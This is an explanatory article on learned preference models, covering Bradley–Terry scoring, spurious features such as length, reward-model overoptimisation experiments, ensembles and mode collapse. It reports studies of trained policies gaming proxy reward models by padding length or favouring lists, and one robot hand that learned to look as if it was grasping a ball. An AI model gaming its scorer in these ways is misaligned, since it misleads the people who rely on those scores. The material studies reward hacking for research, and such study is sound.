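# How learned preference models and the producers who target them converge on the same features

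## How past choices become a score that producers aim for

A preference model is a statistical model that uses people's past choices to predict which of several things people will prefer. Chatbot developers train one, usually called a reward model, on pairs of answers and then use its predictions to train the chatbot. Models that rate generated images use the same idea, as do recommendation systems on video platforms, where the recorded choices are clicks and viewing time.

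The prediction is a number, called the score. The score starts to affect what gets made when it is used to choose which answers a training run reinforces or which videos appear at the top of a page. Anyone who makes answers or videos then has a reason to make the kind that scores well. A learned model used this way is a scorer, and whoever or whatever makes the outputs is a producer. A producer can be a language model in training, a company, a video creator, a job applicant, or a seller. If many producers aim for the same score, their outputs may cluster around the few features that raise it most. The extent varies from case to case, but choices become a score in much the same way in all of them.

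### From pairs of outputs to a score

The score is built from a record of comparisons. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, describes how companies collect them. Paid annotators talk to a chatbot and pick the better of two replies. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two replies side by side, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user selects. Some annotators also rate how much better the winner is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to "chosen" or "rejected" before training. "Chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the alternative on the screen, so both answers may be wrong or both may be right.

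The standard way from comparisons to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap affects the result, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. This becomes important when producers start to change their outputs.

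In a reward model, r is the output of a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer as input. For each recorded pair, training computes the probability that the formula assigns to the choice people made, then adjusts the network to raise that probability. The strength of each adjustment is one minus the probability, so it is 0.27 when the formula gives people's choice a probability of 73%, and 0.73 when it gives their choice 27%.

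Turning choices into a score loses some information. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from earlier work, among annotators and between annotators and researchers. They point out that current techniques treat the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. They also give an example of how choices omit the strength of a preference. Outputs of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator, while outputs of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator overlooks their value in 60% of cases and rates them 0. The evaluator's valuations average 4 for type B and 1 for type A, yet type A wins 60% of the comparisons. A score fitted to such choices favours outputs with small but obvious value over outputs with greater value that evaluators often miss.

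### Why the score credits features that merely came along

A preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. A human reviewer preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. A reward model that writes out its reasons also picked the first, but for its better structure, and described both answers as factually correct. Scoring against the label alone counts this as a success. In the paper's test on a public set of human comparisons, about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a critique that did not match the human one. These figures are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches for both models, including itself, but the models clearly often picked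 the right answer without giving the right reason.

For simple scorers there is an exact account of how much credit an accompanying feature receives. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that scores are weighted sums of features and that score gaps stay small. The training then comes down to logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected answers, which is also what fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a weighted-sum score amounts to. Take just two features, and let q and l be the amounts by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in quality and in length. Their general solution reduces to a weight on length proportional to

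average(q²) × average(l) − average(q × l) × average(q)

The left-hand product differs from zero whenever chosen answers are longer on average, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. The right-hand product differs from zero whenever length gaps correlate with quality gaps, which they call correlation leakage. They prove that if either condition holds, length "generically" receives some weight. Adding more pairs from the same source does not help, because it leaves all four averages unchanged.

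An important exception to "generically" is that the two products cancel when chosen answers are longer by exactly as much as their advantage in quality predicts. This happens if people choose by quality alone, following the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model measures quality exactly. Logistic regression with enough data then finds the true weights, including a weight of zero for length. So a correlation between length and quality is not enough on its own to cause the error.

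Real scorers can measure a text's length exactly, but they can only estimate its truthfulness and usefulness from uncertain signs in the text. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this situation. In the simulation, a hidden variable drives both quality and length, and the reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy proxy for quality. The model then gives length a positive weight even though length has no effect on preference, so padding an answer raises its score without changing its content.

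A scorer can give weight to length even if nobody ever chose an answer for being long. Suppose it has two clues to quality: a direct reading of the content, with an error variance of 2, and length, which rises with quality but has an error variance of 3. If the errors are independent, the best linear estimate weights each clue by the inverse of its error variance, 1/2 against 1/3, so the direct reading gets 60% of the weight and length gets 40%. This weighting is sound for predicting choices, but it becomes a mistake when somebody can change the length without changing the quality.

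Features other than length can enter the score in the same way. Casper and colleagues give the example of confidence. If confident answers from the starting model are also more often correct, the reward model will credit confidence, and training will reinforce it. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the mathematical results by the same team, reports an experiment with features designed to be irrelevant. The team trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but in the training pairs, street numbers, lobby sizes and similar details had a 0.99 correlation with the hotel's value. The model picked the better hotel 92% of the time while the correlation lasted, 74% once the team removed it and 64% when they reversed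 it. Few correlations in natural text are as strong as 0.99, so we can't infer much about commercial chatbots from the size of the drop, but its direction fits the theory.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) recounts that reward models often favour long answers and bold text. In tests on mathematical reasoning, however, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found reward models that markedly preferred shorter answers.

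### Training a language model on the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a score to train a language model. Its three steps are collecting choices, fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model using the reward model. In the last step, the language model is called the policy, which means a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

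Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the one that training started from. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the policy writes, they divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, take the natural logarithm, and average over answers. An answer that has become eight times more probable contributes the logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. Training maximises the score minus some multiple of this average. The larger the multiple, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less the score influences it.

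The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was fitted to. Without the penalty, language models trained this way often learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper and colleagues recall from early experiments. But the penalty also preserves the reference model's tendencies in the final model, whether or not they are wanted.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert points out that developers fit the reward model to classify past choices accurately, but they want it to lead to a good policy. Accurate classification doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a feature that helps to sort existing answers may be a bad one to encourage. Accuracy on past choices is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want.

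Developers therefore repeat the cycle, collecting new choices between the newer model's outputs. Lambert cites 14 such stages of data collection for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Whether repetition corrects a wrong weight depends on the new outputs.

### Producers outside the training run

During training, a policy receives a score for every answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores. Other producers have to work out for themselves what scores well. A company that sells a chatbot can try several versions of its model with users and release the one that wins the most votes. The company then adapts to the voters even if no version was trained on their votes. A video creator sees how many people a recommendation system sent to each upload and makes more of what did well. Job applicants rarely learn their score. They either get an interview or hear nothing, and they rely on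 advice about what screening software favors or have a language model write the application. A seller whose customers shop through an AI assistant can test product descriptions on a similar assistant before publishing them.

These producers do not need to know the weights to raise their scores. They can try variants and keep the better ones, or copy a successful rival. But producers who copy each other grow alike even in features that the scorer ignores, so similarity in a market with a scorer does not prove that the scorer caused it.

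### Narrowing, convergence and the retraining loop

People use the word "convergence" for several different changes, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Narrowing is a loss of variety among one producer's outputs, as when a chatbot that once told a hundred different jokes now tells five. Convergence proper is growing similarity between different producers' outputs, as when chatbots from two rival companies come to tell the same jokes. Either can occur alone. The two chatbots may each shrink to five jokes with none in common, or both may come to tell the same hundred. A researcher can detect narrowing by sampling one producer many times. Detecting convergence requires comparing producers and, strictly, an earlier measurement too, since the producers may always have been alike.

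In a retraining loop, producers adapt to a scorer, their outputs supply the next round of choices, and developers refit the scorer on those choices. The scorer and the producers can then reinforce each other. Casper and colleagues warn that in RLHF, features the reward model overrates can gradually fill the new data while underrated ones disappear, and that the error becomes hard to correct once the policy no longer produces alternatives to compare. Such a loop can lead to narrowing or convergence, but both can also arise when nobody refits the scorer.

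### An example with quality and length

Suppose a scorer uses the weights from the calculation above, 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on length. Suppose also that a producer needs 4 hours of work, such as research, to add a unit of quality and 1 hour to add a unit of length. Each producer has 4 hours.

Spending the whole budget on quality produces one unit of it and adds 0.6 to the score. Spending it all on length produces four units and adds 1.6. No mixture does better, because each unit of budget adds 0.15 when spent on quality and 0.40 when spent on length. Producers choose features by weight divided by the budget each unit takes, so they add length even though the scorer gives quality the larger weight. Every producer does this, whatever answer they start with, because the score is a weighted sum and an extra unit of length adds 0.4 to a short, careful answer and to a long, careless one alike.

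Competition puts producers who refuse to pad at a disadvantage. If two producers start out equal and one improves quality while the other pads, the padded output scores 1.0 higher. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a prediction that 73% of people will prefer the padded output, even though its quality is one unit lower.

Producers can all lengthen their outputs without the lengths getting closer. If outputs with lengths of 2 and 6 grow to 6 and 10, the gap between them is still 4. For the lengths to meet, the scorer has to stop rewarding extra length at some point. If it gives no credit for length beyond 10, the producer of the shorter output uses its next budget to reach 10, while the producer already there turns to quality. Real scorers probably have such a limit, since nobody prefers an endless answer, and the limit determines how much producers pad their outputs before they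 work on quality.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. In the example, every score rises by 1.6 but quality does not rise.

Refitting the model on the longer outputs does not correct this if all producers added the same four units. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between outputs, and the differences in length have not changed. If people still choose by quality, the new choices match the old ones, the refitted weights are 0.6 and 0.4 again, and producers put their next budget into length too.

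Uneven padding does change the weights. Suppose that some producers pad heavily and others lightly, for reasons unrelated to quality, so that the error variance of length as a clue doubles from 3 to 6. The weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A budget of 4 now adds 0.75 to the score if spent on quality and 1.0 if spent on length, so padding is still the better choice, but by a smaller margin. Quality becomes the better choice only when the error variance passes 8, which brings the weight on length below 0.2. Producers then stop padding, length slowly recovers its value as a clue, and a later refit may bring the old weights back.

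The outcome also depends on which producers pad their outputs. If the best producers have the largest budgets, long outputs will be better on average and the refit will raise the weight on length, making the retraining loop self-confirming. If weak producers pad to cover their weakness, the weight falls and may turn negative. If all outputs reach the same length, the new data contain no information about how length affects choices, so the fitting method determines the weight.

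Developers can supply the missing comparisons. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good outputs that differ in the accompanying features, and picking the winner of each pair at random. In the hotel experiment, adding 30% of ties with strong contrasts raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 64% to 87% and left it at 92% on data like the training set. Other features have been harder to correct for. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) inserted emojis into pairs of answers in which the safe answer was always the right choice. The safe answer usually had more emojis than the other in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties picked for their expected effect, the model chose correctly in 68.4% of test pairs, compared with 59.3% for 500 ties picked at random and 50% for guessing.

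Ties also require someone to judge that two outputs are equally good, which was uncertain to begin with. Lowering the weight on one feature can lead producers to target the next easiest one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for length alone shifts optimisation towards other features that correlate with quality in the data, most likely flattery and expressed confidence.

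## Training against a reward model when the true score is known

When a developer trains a chatbot against a reward model, a rising score alone does not show whether people would like the answers better. To check, the developer would have to ask people at many points in the run, and measuring a small difference takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They could then train smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimise a language model against the smaller ones, and look up the gold score at any point.

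### The experiment

The gold model, from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. To make training data for the proxies, the researchers had a policy answer each prompt twice and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing.

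They optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, but the selected answers have a different distribution from answers sampled without selection. The KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats this figure as an upper limit, so the true divergence may be smaller.

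### How the gold score rises and falls

With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Optimising past the peak is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold curves well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the measure of distance from the starting policy:

best-of-n gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement-learning gain = d(α − β log d)

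The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
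| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Ten answers bring over 70% of the largest possible gain. Past the peak, the gain declines slowly because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. It would take 200 billion answers to eliminate the gain, and nobody will draw that many. With a worse proxy (β = 0.5), the gain peaks at about 6 answers and is gone by about 150.

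Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested whether it predicted the results of a run with 60,000. They were less successful with the proxy scores, for which they found no satisfactory formula.

In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Distances don't compare well between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither score. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

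One example shows the decline on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, but four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Policy size had surprisingly little effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

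The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. A run with the penalty followed the same curve of gold score against distance but stopped earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In those settings, a developer could have got the same protection by stopping a run without the penalty sooner.

Why does the gold score fall, when it could just level off? Ordinary noise does not explain it. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If the two have equal variance, answers that score 4 above average on the proxy are on average 2 above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but harder selection still raises the gold score. (With noise that produces extreme values more often, even this can fail.)

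Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that gives longer answers higher scores keeps doing so for answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The problem persists without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They found a similar rise and fall, according to a later paper discussed next.

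### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons.

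Their argument starts from a simple model. Each possible answer has a gold score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The comparisons carry no information about answers that never appear in them. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m), and a separate argument shows that a policy within a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these give

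gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Because a logarithm grows slowly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the cap on the gain only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, even if every answer is relevant (p = 1). The useful KL divergence rises from 7.6 to 14.5, so each tenfold increase in data justifies at most about 2.3 more units. The true figure may be about half that, because the procedure that Aouad and colleagues construct to approach the limit has roughly √M where the limit has M.

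The theorem explains why further optimisation stops helping, but it does not predict that the gold score will fall. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons, and optimising against such an estimate does no harm on average. Real proxies are worse estimates, so optimising against them could cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, log M for 99.0%, and a straight line in M for only 57.1%. The tests clearly separated the first two only for the larger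 proxies trained on noise-free labels. So the data support slow, roughly logarithmic growth much more firmly than they support the square root.

The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt, so its results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. The researchers reweighted the answers they had already sampled as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, and got similar curves without training any policies.

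### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeating the cycle with new comparisons on the policy's latest answers. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances are additive, the gain in true score rises by βd log k. A single run's gain is βd at its peak, so four rounds covering the same distance would multiply it by about 2.4.

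Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then fitted a new proxy reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and trained a policy against it. They varied which rounds' comparisons went into the proxy, how they combined the proxies, and which policy each round started from.

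Retraining the proxy restored much of the lost gold score. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences, provided that each round had restarted from the original policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Pooling also gave the last proxy four times as much data, which would help by itself. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also improved greatly on the first round, so the new outputs must have mattered apart from the amount of data. The first proxy also had only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much, which may have made the initial collapse worse than usual.

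Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. On average, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but their distributions over individual answers diverged again whenever a policy moved far enough from its starting point.

A policy that had overoptimised was hard to correct with further training. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new proxies. Its outputs had become much less random, so training had less variety to select from. Starting from a blend of old and new policies worked better on average but could not recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable.

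This counts against the estimate of 2.4, which assumes that each round continues from the last. It doesn't directly refute the estimate, which also assumes short rounds, because Wolf and colleagues ran theirs long enough to overoptimise. Still, developers have the option of resetting, which other producers mostly lack. A video platform that refits its recommendation system, for example, cannot return its creators to their earlier habits.

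Such a loop is also not guaranteed to settle down. Wolf and colleagues connect their results to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. In that theory, a reward model is stable if refitting it on the outputs of a policy optimised for it gives the same reward model. Repeated refitting reliably leads to a stable model only under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

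### Averaging several reward models

Retraining requires new labels in every round. Developers can also fit several reward models to existing labels and average their scores, a method called an ensemble. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one model overrates because of an error gets lower scores from the others.

How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors. Let J models have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

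σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out. Five models with independent errors reduce the variance to a fifth. At a correlation of 0.5 they reduce it only to 0.6σ², which makes them worth 1.7 independent models, and no number of further models would be worth more than 2. Under fairly general assumptions, the most by which best-of-n overstates quality is proportional to the square root of this variance, so five such models lower that limit by just 23%. In a small test of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

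Eisenstein and colleagues examined why the errors differ. At each model size, they trained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out human comparisons, but they disagreed about new outputs. Given 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models ranked different ones first more than half the time. Reward models built on the same language model agreed more.

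In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used reward models to select the best of several candidates, and a larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the unoptimised policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models built on one language model, and 90% with an ensemble of five built on five different language models.

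All members of the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50%, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members alone. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the mean bias that Moya and colleagues describe can hardly be the cause. The summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. On another task, in which the reward models checked summaries for factual consistency, all the policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

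In these experiments, separate policies trained against separate scorers converged on the same features. Producers who aim for different scores can therefore converge when the scorers learned from the same choices, although the policies here also started from the same point.

Afrin and Shihab prove that errors shared by all the reward models cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. Looking for answers on which the models disagree reveals only the errors they don't share, so finding the shared ones takes outside evidence of quality, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

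One test used school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known, and had a small language model write 32 attempts at each. The attempt with the highest average score from five reward models was correct for 10% of the test problems, though about 37% had at least one correct attempt. Using five reward models instead of one improved the selection by about three percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did detectably better than a plain average.

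### What the gold score leaves out about people

In the riddle about holes and water, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was a pothole that damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as the better answer, though most people would prefer the sponge.

The gold score is also the output of a preference model, and may reward length or confidence for the same reasons as the proxy. If both overrate a feature, optimisation can make answers worse for people while the gold score rises. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. They measured less overoptimisation with the reward model than with PaLM 2. This suggests that gold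 curves may peak too late, though PaLM 2 isn't a human judge either.

The choice of gold model can also change the result. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both kept out of their ensembles. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model ranked higher tended slightly to rank lower with the other.

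Aouad and colleagues simulated disagreement among human annotators by adding random errors to the labels, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's ranking. They still found roughly logarithmic growth. But this method assumes a single true score, which doesn't exist when two groups of people consistently want different things. A policy that moves towards what one group wants may then move away from what the other wants.

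Gao and colleagues also note that the answers annotators choose can differ from what the annotators want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Experiments with a gold model cannot detect this kind of failure, because the gold model's score is defined as the truth.

A gold model also scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalize a policy for answering every question with a list. Someone who reads fifty of those answers may well mind the repetition.

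## Why preference training narrows one model's answers

A model can repeat itself when given the same prompt many times. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's chatbot model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to make up a random person. More than one in ten had the first name Astrid. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most probable output of a distribution.

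Scoring each answer separately allows the repetition to continue, but doesn't explain why it starts. The main explanations all begin with a formula for the policy that RLHF would produce if training worked perfectly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training maximises the average score r minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is the size of the penalty. Writing π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, the best possible policy is

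π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by Z, its sum over all answers, gives probabilities that add up to 1.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms, r(y) equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the quantity that training maximises into

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

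where KL(π‖π*) is the divergence of the policy π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this means for two answers, A and B:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

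Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B the same probability, and A scores 0.1 higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.5% of people should prefer A, a nearly even split. Yet A becomes 2.7 times as probable as B at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as probable at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor has 44 digits.

If A and B have equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same, whatever β is. This is usual in mathematics, where developers often give every correct solution a score of 1 and every wrong one a score of 0. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the best policy. Training can remove the wrong solutions, but it doesn't make a rare correct solution more frequent relative to other correct ones.

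GX-Chen and colleagues therefore regard mode collapse as the result of optimising the objective correctly. When β is small and the scores differ slightly, the optimal policy has little variety, so better optimisation would only bring the model closer to that policy.

### Typicality bias

The formula does not determine which answers get higher scores. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer familiar or predictable text, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and draw on older psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have seen before.

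To put typicality into the score, they use the reference model's own probabilities, since a model trained on a huge amount of text gives typical text a high probability:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the best policy, the extra term becomes π_ref(y) to the power α/β, which multiplies the π_ref(y) already there:

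π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1, then rescaling them to sum to 1, makes large ones larger and small ones smaller. If three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing them by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The least typical answer now appears in about 5 of 100 samples, down from 20, although it is as good as the other two.

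Zhang and colleagues measured the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more helpful answer in each pair was also more probable under a base model, which is a language model not yet trained as a chatbot. They estimated α at 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with a standard error of 0.07 for each. When an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose from about 41% to 59%.

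However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects real quality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, but the researchers could not control for correctness there. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of those datasets, so that dataset is not evidence of what people prefer.

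The estimates also need to be converted before they go into the exponent. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. The exponent is then 1.06 at β = 0.1, compared with 6.7 without the conversion, and 1.57 at β = 0.01. If the same estimate held for answers of five tokens, the exponent at β = 0.1 would be about 2.1, so the bias should affect names and one-line replies much more than essays.

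### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Typicality bias is not necessary for narrowing. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider a population that simply disagrees. If a share p of people prefer A to B, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score that is higher by log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy then has

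π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues, so training raises the odds of the vote to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the best policy chooses A this often:

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
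| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues apply the result to synonyms. They expect the trained model to use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even though most people hardly care which one a sentence uses. This requires at least a slight majority to prefer one word, because at exactly 50% the odds are 1 and the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio between the two. The table shows how slight the majority can be when β is small.

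Whether the amplification does harm depends on why people disagree. In the HH-RLHF dataset, which the researchers used in some experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. Following the majority then cancels out individual mistakes. But on a question such as how best to reduce income inequality, people in the minority haven't made a mistake, and a model that always gives the most popular answer hides their view.

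### Where the explanations agree and where they compete

Typicality bias and majority amplification fit into the same equation:

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = (1 + α/β) × log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r_true(A) − r_true(B))/β

Typicality acts through the first term and disagreement about merit through the second, so both can affect the same model. A smaller β strengthens both effects.

Typicality bias and majority amplification favour different answers, though. Typicality bias pushes the policy towards answers to which the reference model already gave high probability. Rival companies' models may share these answers if they were trained on similar text. Majority amplification pushes the policy towards whatever most raters liked, even if the reference model seldom produced it. The two effects can partly cancel when most raters like an unusual answer.

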